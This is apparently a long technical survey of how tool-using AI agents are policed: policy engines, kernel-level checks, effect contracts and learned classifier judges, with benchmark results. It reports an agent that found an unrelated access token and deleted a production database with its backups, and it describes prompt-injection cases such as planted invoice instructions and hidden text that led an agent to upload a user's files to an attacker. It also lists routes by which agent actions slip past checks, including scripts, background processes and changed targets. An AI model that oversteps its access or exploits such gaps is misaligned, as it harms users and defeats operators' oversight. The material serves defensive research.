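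The anchoring condition keeps the policy usable. Palumbo and colleagues also ran a stricter policy, from a system called FIDES, which blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. That policy would also block the genuine payment, and in their tests the agent completed far fewer tasks under it.

Their own policy tests for consent separately. It sorts consequential tools into classes such as deletion or cancellation, and a tool may run only if the user's original request asked for that class of effect. An instruction in an email doesn't count as consent. If the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, this rule would block a payment even to a known supplier.

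Because one graph can cover several agents, taint follows the email's text from the agent that reads it to the agent that holds the transfer tool. The graph can also trace approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested a system of five agents that studies drug side effects, where one agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. That agent made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. With FORGE, it also got the approval and finished the task every time.

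The invoice case is hard for all three designs because the software cannot establish that the firm's account number is genuine if the number appears only in the email. Someone must have recorded it earlier or must check it now.

A trustworthy origin doesn't make a value correct either. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance agent that reports three cycles of remaining life for a healthy machine. The agent may use the tool and the data came from an approved sensor, so the call passes rules about permission and origin. ConfGuard adds a rule based on physics, that a machine's estimated remaining life should never rise and should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. A payment system could similarly compare an invoice with those of previous months.

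### Who writes the policy

Developers know their tools well, but they make ordinary programming mistakes. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a sample requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it permits only amounts under 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly 500. This mistake is harmless, but the reverse mistake would allow something the policy's owner meant to block.

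A worse error is to count the wrong event, which can create the gap between decision and execution that Fernandez described. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, gives an example from AWS in which a spending limit adds up completed transfers, so three transfers of $2,000 all pass if they arrive before any has settled. The limit should have counted requested transfers instead.

Even specialists can write rules that permit more than they intended. Palumbo and colleagues wanted to let a user ask an agent to delete the largest file without naming it. Their rule accepted a deletion if any list of files in the session showed that file as the largest. But once the agent deletes that file and lists the files again, the new list shows another file as the largest, so the rule would permit deleting that one too. They added a rule that refuses the deletion if any list in the session shows a different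 file as the largest.

An administrator can set rules for a whole organisation but doesn't know what each user will ask for. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy that allows every task is too loose to stop attacks, while one written for a single task blocks the others. Progent therefore lets administrators set permanent rules, which it applies before the task's rules, so a task's policy can't allow a call that a permanent rule forbids.

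A language model can easily write rules for each task, but it may misjudge what the task needs. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a collection of attacks in ten settings, most failures of Progent's model-written policies involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

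Models can also translate an existing rulebook into formal rules ahead of time. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with an airline's customer-service policy. Their procedure splits the text into numbered requirements and links every rule to one of them. A model then describes each rule in plain language without seeing the original wording, which helps reveal differences in meaning. The rules are revised until they give the same verdicts as a language-model judge on recorded conversations, or until someone attributes any remaining disagreement to the judge.

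They made five translations this way and ran each 15 times on tasks it had not encountered. Two matched the handwritten policy, with no failures. The worst failed a third of its runs. Seven of the eight failures across the five translations were on one task, in which the translated policy blocked a cancellation it should have allowed. The original policy required a particular kind of reason for cancelling only when the customer relied on travel insurance, but the faulty translations imposed extra conditions on every cancellation.

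The recorded conversations could not expose this mistake because they contained three decisions about cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations. A rule that banned every cancellation would have matched those labels. Anyone testing a translated policy or handwritten rules therefore needs examples of actions to allow as well as actions to block.

### Engines in commercial use

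Amazon's service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers can write Cedar rules directly or describe them in English. If they use English, the service drafts the rules, checks them against the tools' definitions and uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to trigger. These checks would catch a self-contradictory spending cap like the one in the previous section, but they can't confirm that the rules match what the customer intended. Before enforcing a policy, customers can also run it in a mode that only logs its decisions, which is a sensible way to find needless refusals.

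A standard Cedar policy evaluates the current request without access to the session's history. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's operators determine whether something has happened within a given period, how often, with how many different values, or with what running total. Ray's daily cap needs a running total across all of the day's sessions.

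For the cleaning invoice, the simpler kind of rule, such as a list of approved accounts, could block payment to the stranger's account without any record of the email. Such a list is probably the most practical protection for an assistant that only pays known suppliers. Tracking where data came from is more valuable when legitimate recipients can't all be listed in advance, as with email.

Microsoft's toolkit accepts rules written in Cedar, YAML or Rego, which is the language of a widely used general-purpose policy engine. As of April 2026, the toolkit judged each call separately and could not yet detect a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. Microsoft's specification has eight points where an engine can intervene, including before the model receives its input and after a tool returns a result. A policy applied after a tool returns a result could withhold the cleaning firm's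 email until it has been checked for planted instructions, which would require a classifier.

### What the designs stopped in tests

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles email and files, banking, travel bookings and team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Each security test pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a certain account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the benchmark hides the attacker's text where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program generally checks the simulated world to see whether the attacker's goal was met, so the score doesn't depend on another model grading the run.

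Later versions of the benchmark have 35 attacker goals. Pairing each goal with every ordinary task in the same setting gives 949 attack cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark into MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran all 949 cases on each of five models.

| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
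|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL, separately on each agent | MultiAgentDojo, 949 cases on each of 5 models | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL, extended across agents | MultiAgentDojo, same cases | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| FORGE, with its own policy | AgentDojo, 949 cases run 5 times | 25.2% | 1.7% |

The results in the table don't show which design is best. Progent and FORGE were both tested on AgentDojo with the same release of GPT-4o, yet 39.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in one study and 25.2% in the other, so the attacks must have differed in strength or selection. Shi and colleagues also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop harm through permitted actions. With each of the three designs, the agent completed fewer tasks in at least some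 of the tests.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test in which Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every policy expansion. Monotonic confinement provides no guarantee in that case, so the figure mainly reflects how well GPT-4o writes narrow rules. When the initial policy stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

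The CaMeL tests used no policies on data, so they show how well the fixed plan works by itself. Every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents crossed a boundary between them. Two of the five models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without an outside defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model covered in large-scale tests.

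Whether attackers adapt matters a great deal for defences that rely on a model's judgement. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attackers broke eight published defences against prompt injection and succeeded more than half the time against each. Of the three designs here, only Progent faced adaptive attacks in these studies. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of planted text aimed at the model that writes the policy, and an automated tool that searches for effective attacks. The attacks' success rate rose only slightly, even with automatic approval.

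The tests of CaMeL and FORGE used fixed attacks. Persuasive text can't change a Datalog rule's verdict, so adapting the attacks should help less against FORGE than against a classifier. But an attacker can also search for cases the rules don't cover, which a fixed set of attacks doesn't do. FORGE's tests found one such case by accident. In three runs, the agent booked an expensive hotel for the attacker on the dates the user had asked for. The user had set a price limit, but the policy had no rule about prices.

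FORGE's other apparent failures were mostly of two kinds. For one attack in the team-chat setting, AgentDojo counts an attempted call as a success even if the monitor blocks it. Shi and colleagues had to correct their results by hand for the same problem. When Palumbo and colleagues also had the harness repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, AgentDojo scored 43 of 4,745 attacks as successful, but 33 of these were blocked attempts. In the other ten, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final answer. The agent did so without a tool call, so FORGE had nothing to check.

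## Which of an agent's actions reach the check?

A policy engine can only check actions that reach its enforcement point. Suppose the operator of Ray's assistant puts a correct, working check of the daily cap in front of the transfer tool, but also lets the assistant write and run small programs to tidy its files. If one of those programs finds the bank login and transfers money by contacting the bank directly, it bypasses the transfer tool, and the check never runs.

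### Four places for a check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares four places where operators put such a check. One is a gateway, a program on the network between the harness and the tool servers (separate programs that offer tools to agents). Microsoft's toolkit can work this way. A gateway receives the whole request, so its rules can depend on the payee and the amount. But a harness can start tool servers on its own machine and exchange messages with them locally, and an agent's code can open its own network connections. These messages and connections bypass the gateway unless the operator reroutes or blocks them.

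The harness's permission system checks each tool call as the harness sends it out, wherever the tool runs. It has access to the tool's name, the arguments and the session's context, so it is well suited to enforcing rules about the task. But the check happens before the tool starts, so approving a script in effect approves everything the script does.

An engine inside the harness process runs at the same step but evaluates a separate set of formal rules. Toyoda and colleagues put Progent, CaMeL and FORGE in this group, and say such an engine has the argument values but not the tool's name or the session. That description seems too narrow, since every Progent rule names a tool.

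The fourth place is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program on the machine uses system calls to ask the kernel to open files, start programs and send network traffic. A check here can cover a script's actions as well as the tool call that started the script. But the kernel receives only a request to open a certain file or connect to a certain address, with no record of the user's task or the tool behind it. A kernel check must also handle events from programs unrelated to the agent.

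### What guardscope measured

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can have an effect and worked out which of them a check would cover in each of eight designs.

| Where the check is | Paths always checked, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | nothing |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | full request |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1, plus 1 blocked | full request |
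| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3, plus 1 blocked | full request |
| Harness permissions | 5 | tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | all of the above |
| Engine inside the harness process | 5 | argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | files, network addresses, process history |

The counts leave out paths whose outcome depends on how an operator connects the parts, such as work that one agent delegates to another.

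Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- operations that a tool's code performs directly on files or the network
- traffic that goes through another program on the same machine
- work handed to a scheduler to run later
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back into the harness

Adding a gateway on top of the harness's permissions doesn't help with any of these, because it only gives the operator more information about calls the harness already checked. Even a kernel check catches scheduled work only if it monitors where that work runs, and it never covers a tool whose effects stay in the harness's memory.

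To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues built each design with real software and ran the same 15 actions through it. These actions used only four of the 15 paths: calls to remote tool servers, calls to local ones, direct operations by a tool's code, and direct network connections. A program replayed the actions through a harness, without a model, to make every run the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. They counted an action as checked if the control had made a decision about it, prevented if something outside the policy had blocked it, and bypassed if it took effect without a decision.

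Harness permissions and Microsoft's gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials, all ran unchecked.

Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane for the kernel design, as it was the only kernel-level control in their classification. It checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed eight others, which were all seven tool calls and a network action that fell into a documented gap. A kernel control intercepts only the kinds of event its developers have written hooks for, and ActPlane's hooks did not cover the tool calls.

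Across the two runs, the harness, the gateway and ActPlane together checked 14 of the 15 actions. Blocking direct network access would have stopped the remaining one, as it stopped both direct network actions in another run. Toyoda and colleagues did not run this combination, but they recommend combining checks at different layers, and their figures support this. Most of the products they classified have narrower coverage than this combination.

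These results show whether a decision took place, not whether it was right, and the only evidence for 11 of the 15 paths is an analysis of the designs. Other developers have found gaps at the kernel level too. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate for tool calls in the kernel, reports a test over 59 paths and lists six system-call paths that the gate still doesn't cover.

### ActPlane: task rules in the kernel

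In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to give a kernel check some of the task knowledge it lacks. They began by extracting 2,116 statements from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, using 64 popular software projects. Of these statements, 1,361 were policies that required, forbade or set conditions on an action. Zheng and colleagues judged that ActPlane could enforce 607 of these policies. The rest were mostly about file contents or the agent's reasoning and style.

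Few of the rules could be enforced as written. Of the policies that concerned observable actions or file contents, 74% depended on details of the project or the current task. For example, a kernel cannot enforce an instruction to run the full test suite before committing code (saving a version to the project's history) until someone works out which command runs the tests.

ActPlane has an agent read the project and write each rule in a small formal language, and a compiler turns the rules into kernel checks. To enforce a rule that requires testing before a commit, the kernel records when the tests last succeeded and when a source file last changed. If no successful test has followed the latest change, it stops the commit. ActPlane also attaches labels to programs and files. A program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, which spreads to whatever the program writes or starts, so a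 later rule can deny network access to anything that may carry the passwords. When ActPlane stops an action, it also sends the agent the reason and what to do instead.

ActPlane lets an agent write some of its own limits while running, but the agent can only add restrictions and can't weaken any rule that was in place before it started. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the earlier rules. The rules the agent adds are meant to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

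The test of ActPlane used 190 sequences of coding work based on 38 of the rules. In 114 of them, the agent broke a rule, either openly through a tool call or indirectly through a script or another file. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three methods that work on tool calls detected 34–40% and missed nearly all of the best-hidden ones. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, nearly always because the agent had written too broad a rule. After the agent revised its rules once, using the missed cases, detection rose to 95%, though that figure probably overstates how well the revised rules would do on new cases.

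ActPlane detected almost as many violations when it refused actions without an explanation, but the number that ended with the agent complying fell from 86 to 27.

In a second test, an agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 workplace tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, the contents of a file or a change inside another service, so no hook caught it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

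Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for ActPlane in *ContractWarden*. It passed nine of the 19 properties they had chosen for their own kernel monitor. That isn't a fair overall score, because a rival chose the properties, but some of the other ten results did come from missing enforcement points. Cui and colleagues also measured larger slowdowns than Zheng and colleagues, who found 1.9–8.4% on agent work and a large software build. In tests made up of file operations, Cui and colleagues found 33–61% on a virtual machine and 137–179% on a physical one. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down much less.

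*AgentKernel* (2026) instead uses a check at the tool level to set limits in the kernel. Before a tool starts, the check uses the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared needs to work out which system calls the tool should make. It then installs that list in the kernel, so even a malicious tool has to stay within it.

### When the approved action is not the one that runs

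An action can reach the check and still escape it if the operation that runs differs from the one the engine approved. Fernandez's two transfers went wrong because the day's total changed after the decision. The meaning of the request can also change.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, attributes many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, when the action affects whatever object the name refers to at the time it runs. Suppose someone approves a payment to "Cleaning firm", a saved payee, and the account number stored under that name changes before the payment runs. The approval still matches the request, but the money goes to a different account. File names, folders and commands can also come to refer to something different after they are approved.

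An update can also change a tool's code after an operator has examined and approved it, and the approval carries over, as *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. The paper proposes tying the approval to a digital fingerprint of the code, so that any change triggers a new review. This works for tools on the operator's own machine, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a tool on someone else's server can change at any time after approval.

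Sometimes the agent does the checking itself, and what it checked, such as a file, changes before it acts. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to study this flaw. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes, and combining the tool that checks with the tool that acts. All three together reduced the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the same flaw is common across ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

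A restriction can also be lost when one system hands a task to another. In an example from *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The agent gets a credential that lets it send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. None of the checks along the way enforces the restriction to Alice. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the large cloud providers' access controls leave a similar gap, because they determine whether an agent may call a service but not whether a particular call is authorised for the user's task.

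### Making execution depend on the decision

*From Intent to Execution Grant* points out that an "allow" verdict doesn't by itself make execution depend on the decision. It proposes a grant that works only once and covers one exact action with all its details filled in. If the action, the policy or the evidence changes, the engine has to decide again. In 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, exactly one attempt succeeded each time. However, the grant is useful only if the action can't happen without it.

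One way to ensure this is to keep credentials away from the agent. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives them to a separate component, the custodian. The agent proposes an exact operation, and the user approves it with a digital signature that is valid only for that operation. The custodian verifies the signature, uses the secret to carry out the operation, and returns only the result. An agent under an attacker's control can still propose harmful operations, and a careless user might approve one, but the agent can't carry them out alone. Withholding credentials also blocks actions that no check covers. For example, the bank will refuse the transfer from the assistant's file-tidying program if that program has no bank login.

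In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, ran into a credential problem in a test environment. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the production database and its backups in a single request. The heise online article *AI agent deletes data* reports the founder as saying that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletion. A custodian would have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and a token restricted to managing domains could not have deleted the database or its backups.

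Under default denial, the operator blocks every route except those listed, so paths that nobody thought of are closed too. Commey's design, ZTAC, runs the agent in a sandbox where it can reach file contents, other programs and the network only through requests to a trusted program called the broker. The broker works out which object a request refers to, decides whether to allow the request, and confirms at the moment of use that it has reached the same object. A person's approval covers only that object, works once and expires after ten minutes.

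Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC and simpler defences. Against a list of permitted tools, 66 succeeded. Adding a command sandbox reduced that to 56. Against ZTAC, two succeeded and 14 were waiting for a person's decision when the test ended. When Commey kept the broker but removed the agent's sandbox, 12 succeeded, including all ten that bypassed the broker. While building ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of them gaps between a name and an object, so the principle is evidently hard to apply even for someone looking for such gaps.

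The two successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to an approved destination, another case of Lampson's problem of legitimate channels. Anthropic had a similar failure with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that must be able to reach Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service, and the network check allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there. The check now also requires the session's own credential.

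### Rules about effects instead of tools

In the Anthropic case, the rule was about a destination, while the user cared about who received the files. Wei and Xiong propose writing rules about effects, such as disclosing a document to a certain person or spending a certain sum. Each tool call *c* has an effect contract *κ*(*c*), a list of everything the call might do, including to third parties. If *C* is the set of effects that the user has authorised for the task, the gate allows the call only if

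*κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*.

If the user has authorised disclosing the summary to Alice, the gate allows an email to Alice but blocks one to Bob, although both use the same tool. It also blocks any call whose contract is unknown.

Wei and Xiong prove that no unauthorised effect can occur if two assumptions hold: every contract lists all the effects its call really has, and every effect crosses an enforcement point that applies this test. Their two-line proof is that any effect that occurs must be in *κ*(*c*) and therefore in *C*. These assumptions are hard to meet. The guardscope runs show how easily the second one fails. The first requires someone to know everything a tool can do, which is hard when another company runs it. If a contract leaves out an effect, the guarantee fails without warning. Vague contracts block useful work. For example, if the mail provider will certify only that its tool may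 send to anyone, the gate has to refuse the email to Alice too. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how the scheme performs in deployment.

Rules about effects should need less upkeep where tools have good contracts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that one such rule can serve software as different as a calendar and a shop, and could therefore cover new tools unchanged. If the operator gives Ray's assistant a second payment tool, a cap on spending will cover it as long as the tool's contract declares that it spends money. If the cap was written only for the first tool, somebody will have to add a rule for the second.

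Two ways of doing the same job can have different effects. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that can prepare a report from confidential records either locally or through a hosted service. A list of permitted tools might allow both, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another company. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests examine the unauthorised effects an agent could still have produced, as well as what it did. Otherwise, an agent that happens to work locally would make the controls look better than they are.

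## What happens when spotting a violation takes a learned classifier?

Ray's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients has no exact test, because a program can't determine for certain whether a message contains personal data. A search for text patterns would find a card number but miss a sentence saying that the tenant in flat 4 has just started chemotherapy. The gate therefore needs a judge, usually a language model or a smaller classifier, that gives each proposed email a score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold *θ*, so it enforces the rule only as reliably as the judge scores emails.

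### Misses, false blocks and the curve between them

The miss rate *β* is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it stops. Lowering the threshold *θ* reduces misses and increases false blocks. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve.

Ray defines roc(*β*) as the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with a miss rate of at most *β*, given fixed information about each action. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the best rule. That rule ranks observations by the ratio of their probability under a violation to their probability under a permitted action. It then blocks those with the highest ratios until the miss rate falls to *β*, if necessary blocking borderline cases with a set probability. Any other rule with the same miss rate has to block some observations with lower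 ratios instead, so it blocks at least as many permitted actions.

Therefore, no wrapper that uses the same information as the judge can beat the curve. Questioning the judge twice, taking a vote over several prompts or adding a program that reconsiders the score is one more rule on that information, and roc(*β*) is already the minimum over all such rules. A wrapper can still bring a judge that makes poor use of its input closer to the curve.

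Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a two-stage judge whose results show this trade-off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. It missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flags. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

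Whether 17% is tolerable depends on how it compares with human review. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. A careful reviewer would presumably do much better than those testers, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

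### What information the judge gets

Giving the classifier new information can lower the curve itself. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions. The instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output, which carried no authority, in the other. A judge that receives only the call can do no better than chance at telling the two apart. When Ray included the source, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier about 97% of the time. A model with 3 billion parameters did so 56% of the time, and one with half a billion did not improve.

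A learned judge can do worse when it has more information, even though in theory the best possible rule never does, because it can ignore the extra. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and all tool results from its judge's input, so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can influence the judge to approve an action. When its engineers put this material back, the judge did worse on their test of overeager actions. But without this material, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the job number came from a database or the agent made it up.

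Facts about the environment seem safer to add. After the safety lab Apollo Research found attacks that got past the judge, Anthropic gave the judge more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the judge caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

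Ray's broadest comparison tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray gave the judges only the instructions, without the surrounding tool calls or history. Ray measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random violation above a random permitted item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. With so few items, most of the differences between judges could be due to chance. The figures also don't show how the same models would do with the full context of a real tool call.

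### How errors add up over a run

Suppose an agent takes *H* steps, each of them a violation, and the judge's errors are independent. The probability that at least one violation gets through is

1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

If an agent attempts a violation at each of 20 steps and the classifier misses each one independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Most agents don't attempt a violation at every step. If each step is a violation with probability *q*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*, where *β* is the miss rate and *H* is the number of steps. With the same miss rate and number of steps, but only one step in ten a violation on average, the chance is about 9.5%.

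False blocks accumulate in the same way. If the false-block rate is 8.5% per call, about 83% of runs with 20 permitted calls would have at least one false block, compared with 8% of runs if the rate is 0.4%. That is a strong reason to use Anthropic's second stage, even though it misses more violations.

The first formula roughly applies to retries, since an agent may keep proposing versions of the same forbidden action. Claude Code gives the model a reason for each refusal, and after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the model and asks a person. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. The figure is probably lower when the attempts are nearly identical, because a classifier that blocked one command is likely to block a similar one.

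Independence is a doubtful assumption in general. If the judge misses an identity number in one email because the format is unfamiliar, it will probably miss that format in the next 19. In the extreme case where all errors coincide, the chance of any miss in a run of 20 violations is only 5%, but if the judge misses one, it misses all 20. With no assumption about how errors are related, the only safe upper bound on the chance of any miss is the sum of the individual miss probabilities, *Hβ*, which here is 100%.

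Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, work out such worst cases for whole chains of actions. In their example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

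0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool might fail only on files like A, and only when B is harmless. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. An operator who blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block the email under this calculation but send it under the first.

An exact search over all the ways the events could be related is too slow for a live gate, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks only pairs of events. They prove that the result may overstate the worst-case risk but never understates it. They also keep the probabilities until the end instead of turning each into a yes or no. If one message has a 45% chance of containing a secret and another has a 25% chance, a 50% cut-off clears both, although the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%.

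In tests on shell commands, the method flagged every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence flagged only 60–70% of them. But the probabilities were randomly generated, and the correct answer was the worst case itself. The test therefore shows how well the fast calculation matches the slow one, and is only weak evidence of how many leaks a gate would prevent. On long runs that merge many files, the bound rises towards 100%, and the gate eventually blocks everything. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often.

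### A certificate from labelled violations

An operator who wants a guarantee has to choose the threshold with care. Ray uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Let *δ* be the acceptable risk that a run of *H* steps includes a violation. The operator:

1. collects *n* actions known to be violations and has the judge score them;
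2. sorts the scores from lowest to highest;
3. calculates *k*, which is (*n* + 1)*δ*/*H* rounded down to a whole number;
4. sets *θ* to the *k*-th lowest score and blocks every action that scores *θ* or more.

The method assumes that violations in use are exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that the scores don't reveal which violation is new. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks, so it falls below the *k*-th lowest labelled score with probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than *δ*/*H*. Summing over *H* steps bounds the probability of any such error in a run by *δ*, whether or not the errors are independent.

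Dividing the risk equally among the steps means that certification requires many labelled violations. To certify a 5% risk over 20 steps, the gate may miss only 0.25% of violations at each step, and *k* reaches 1 only when *n* is at least 399. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest score of any labelled violation, so one violation to which the judge gives a low score can cause many false blocks. With 398, *k* is zero and the only rule that qualifies is to block everything, which keeps the risk below 5% but prevents the agent from doing anything.

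Labelled violations are scarce. Anthropic's set of real dangerous actions had 52, which would be enough to certify a miss rate of about 1.9% per step, or 38% over 20 steps. Ray had 35 and calibrated on half of them at a time, fewer than the 19 needed to certify 5% for a single step, so all 23 judges blocked everything. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but also blocked 78% of permitted items. A good judge can block far fewer permitted items at the same target. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls.

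Ray also describes calibrating on whole runs instead of single actions, which avoids dividing the risk by 20. By the same arithmetic, 19 recorded runs would then be enough for a 5% target. But whole runs in deployment must resemble the recorded ones. This is a stronger requirement than the one for single violations, and the gate itself may break it by changing what the agent does.

Even when its assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over calibration samples and runs. An operator with an unlucky sample can face a higher risk, and a rare kind of violation can get through every time without breaking the guarantee, as long as the common kinds rarely do.

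### When the violations change

When the firm's new office abroad introduces identity numbers in an unfamiliar format, violations are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the certificate is void. The gate gives no warning, because the judge still produces scores as usual.

The same judge can perform very differently on two sets of cases. Ray ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on the 60 tool calls and on the AgentDojo instructions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a second test of Claude Code's judge, a 2026 study of tasks where authorised and forbidden targets lie close together.

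| Judge | Test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60 selected tool calls | 15% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | AgentDojo instructions | 46% | 10% |
| Claude Code's judge | Anthropic's own cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's judge | deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 20% |

The last row includes actions that never reached the judge, because Claude Code allows file edits inside the project without sending them to it. Among the 160 actions of the kinds that do go to the judge, the miss rate was still 70%. The 17% miss rate did not predict the result on these tasks, and because they were designed to be hard, the 81% rate doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work.

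Anthropic's account of its own misses suggests that ambiguity is so damaging because it leads the judge to misread what the user has permitted. In most of the misses it examined, the judge recognised the danger but misjudged consent, for example by treating a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history. Stating the limits of the user's permission explicitly may help, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that it does.

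Llama Guard's drop fits a wider pattern. Guard models are classifiers sold or published as safety filters, and developers trained many of them on single prompts or short chats. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that existing guard models did significantly worse than general-purpose language models on long records of agents using tools, and it attributes this partly to the mismatch with their training data. Its own guard, built for such records, did far better than the older ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models it tested sometimes refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out through tool calls. A judge that relied on the agent's text would miss these violations.

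Classifiers are also less reliable on unfamiliar subject matter. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models across eight domains and found that models did clearly better in some domains than in others. Two of IBM's models, for instance, did consistently well on finance, education and human resources, where the language is formal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guard models were less accurate on new prompts than on public benchmarks. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to the public benchmarks or had even been trained on them, which would make published scores a poor guide for operators.

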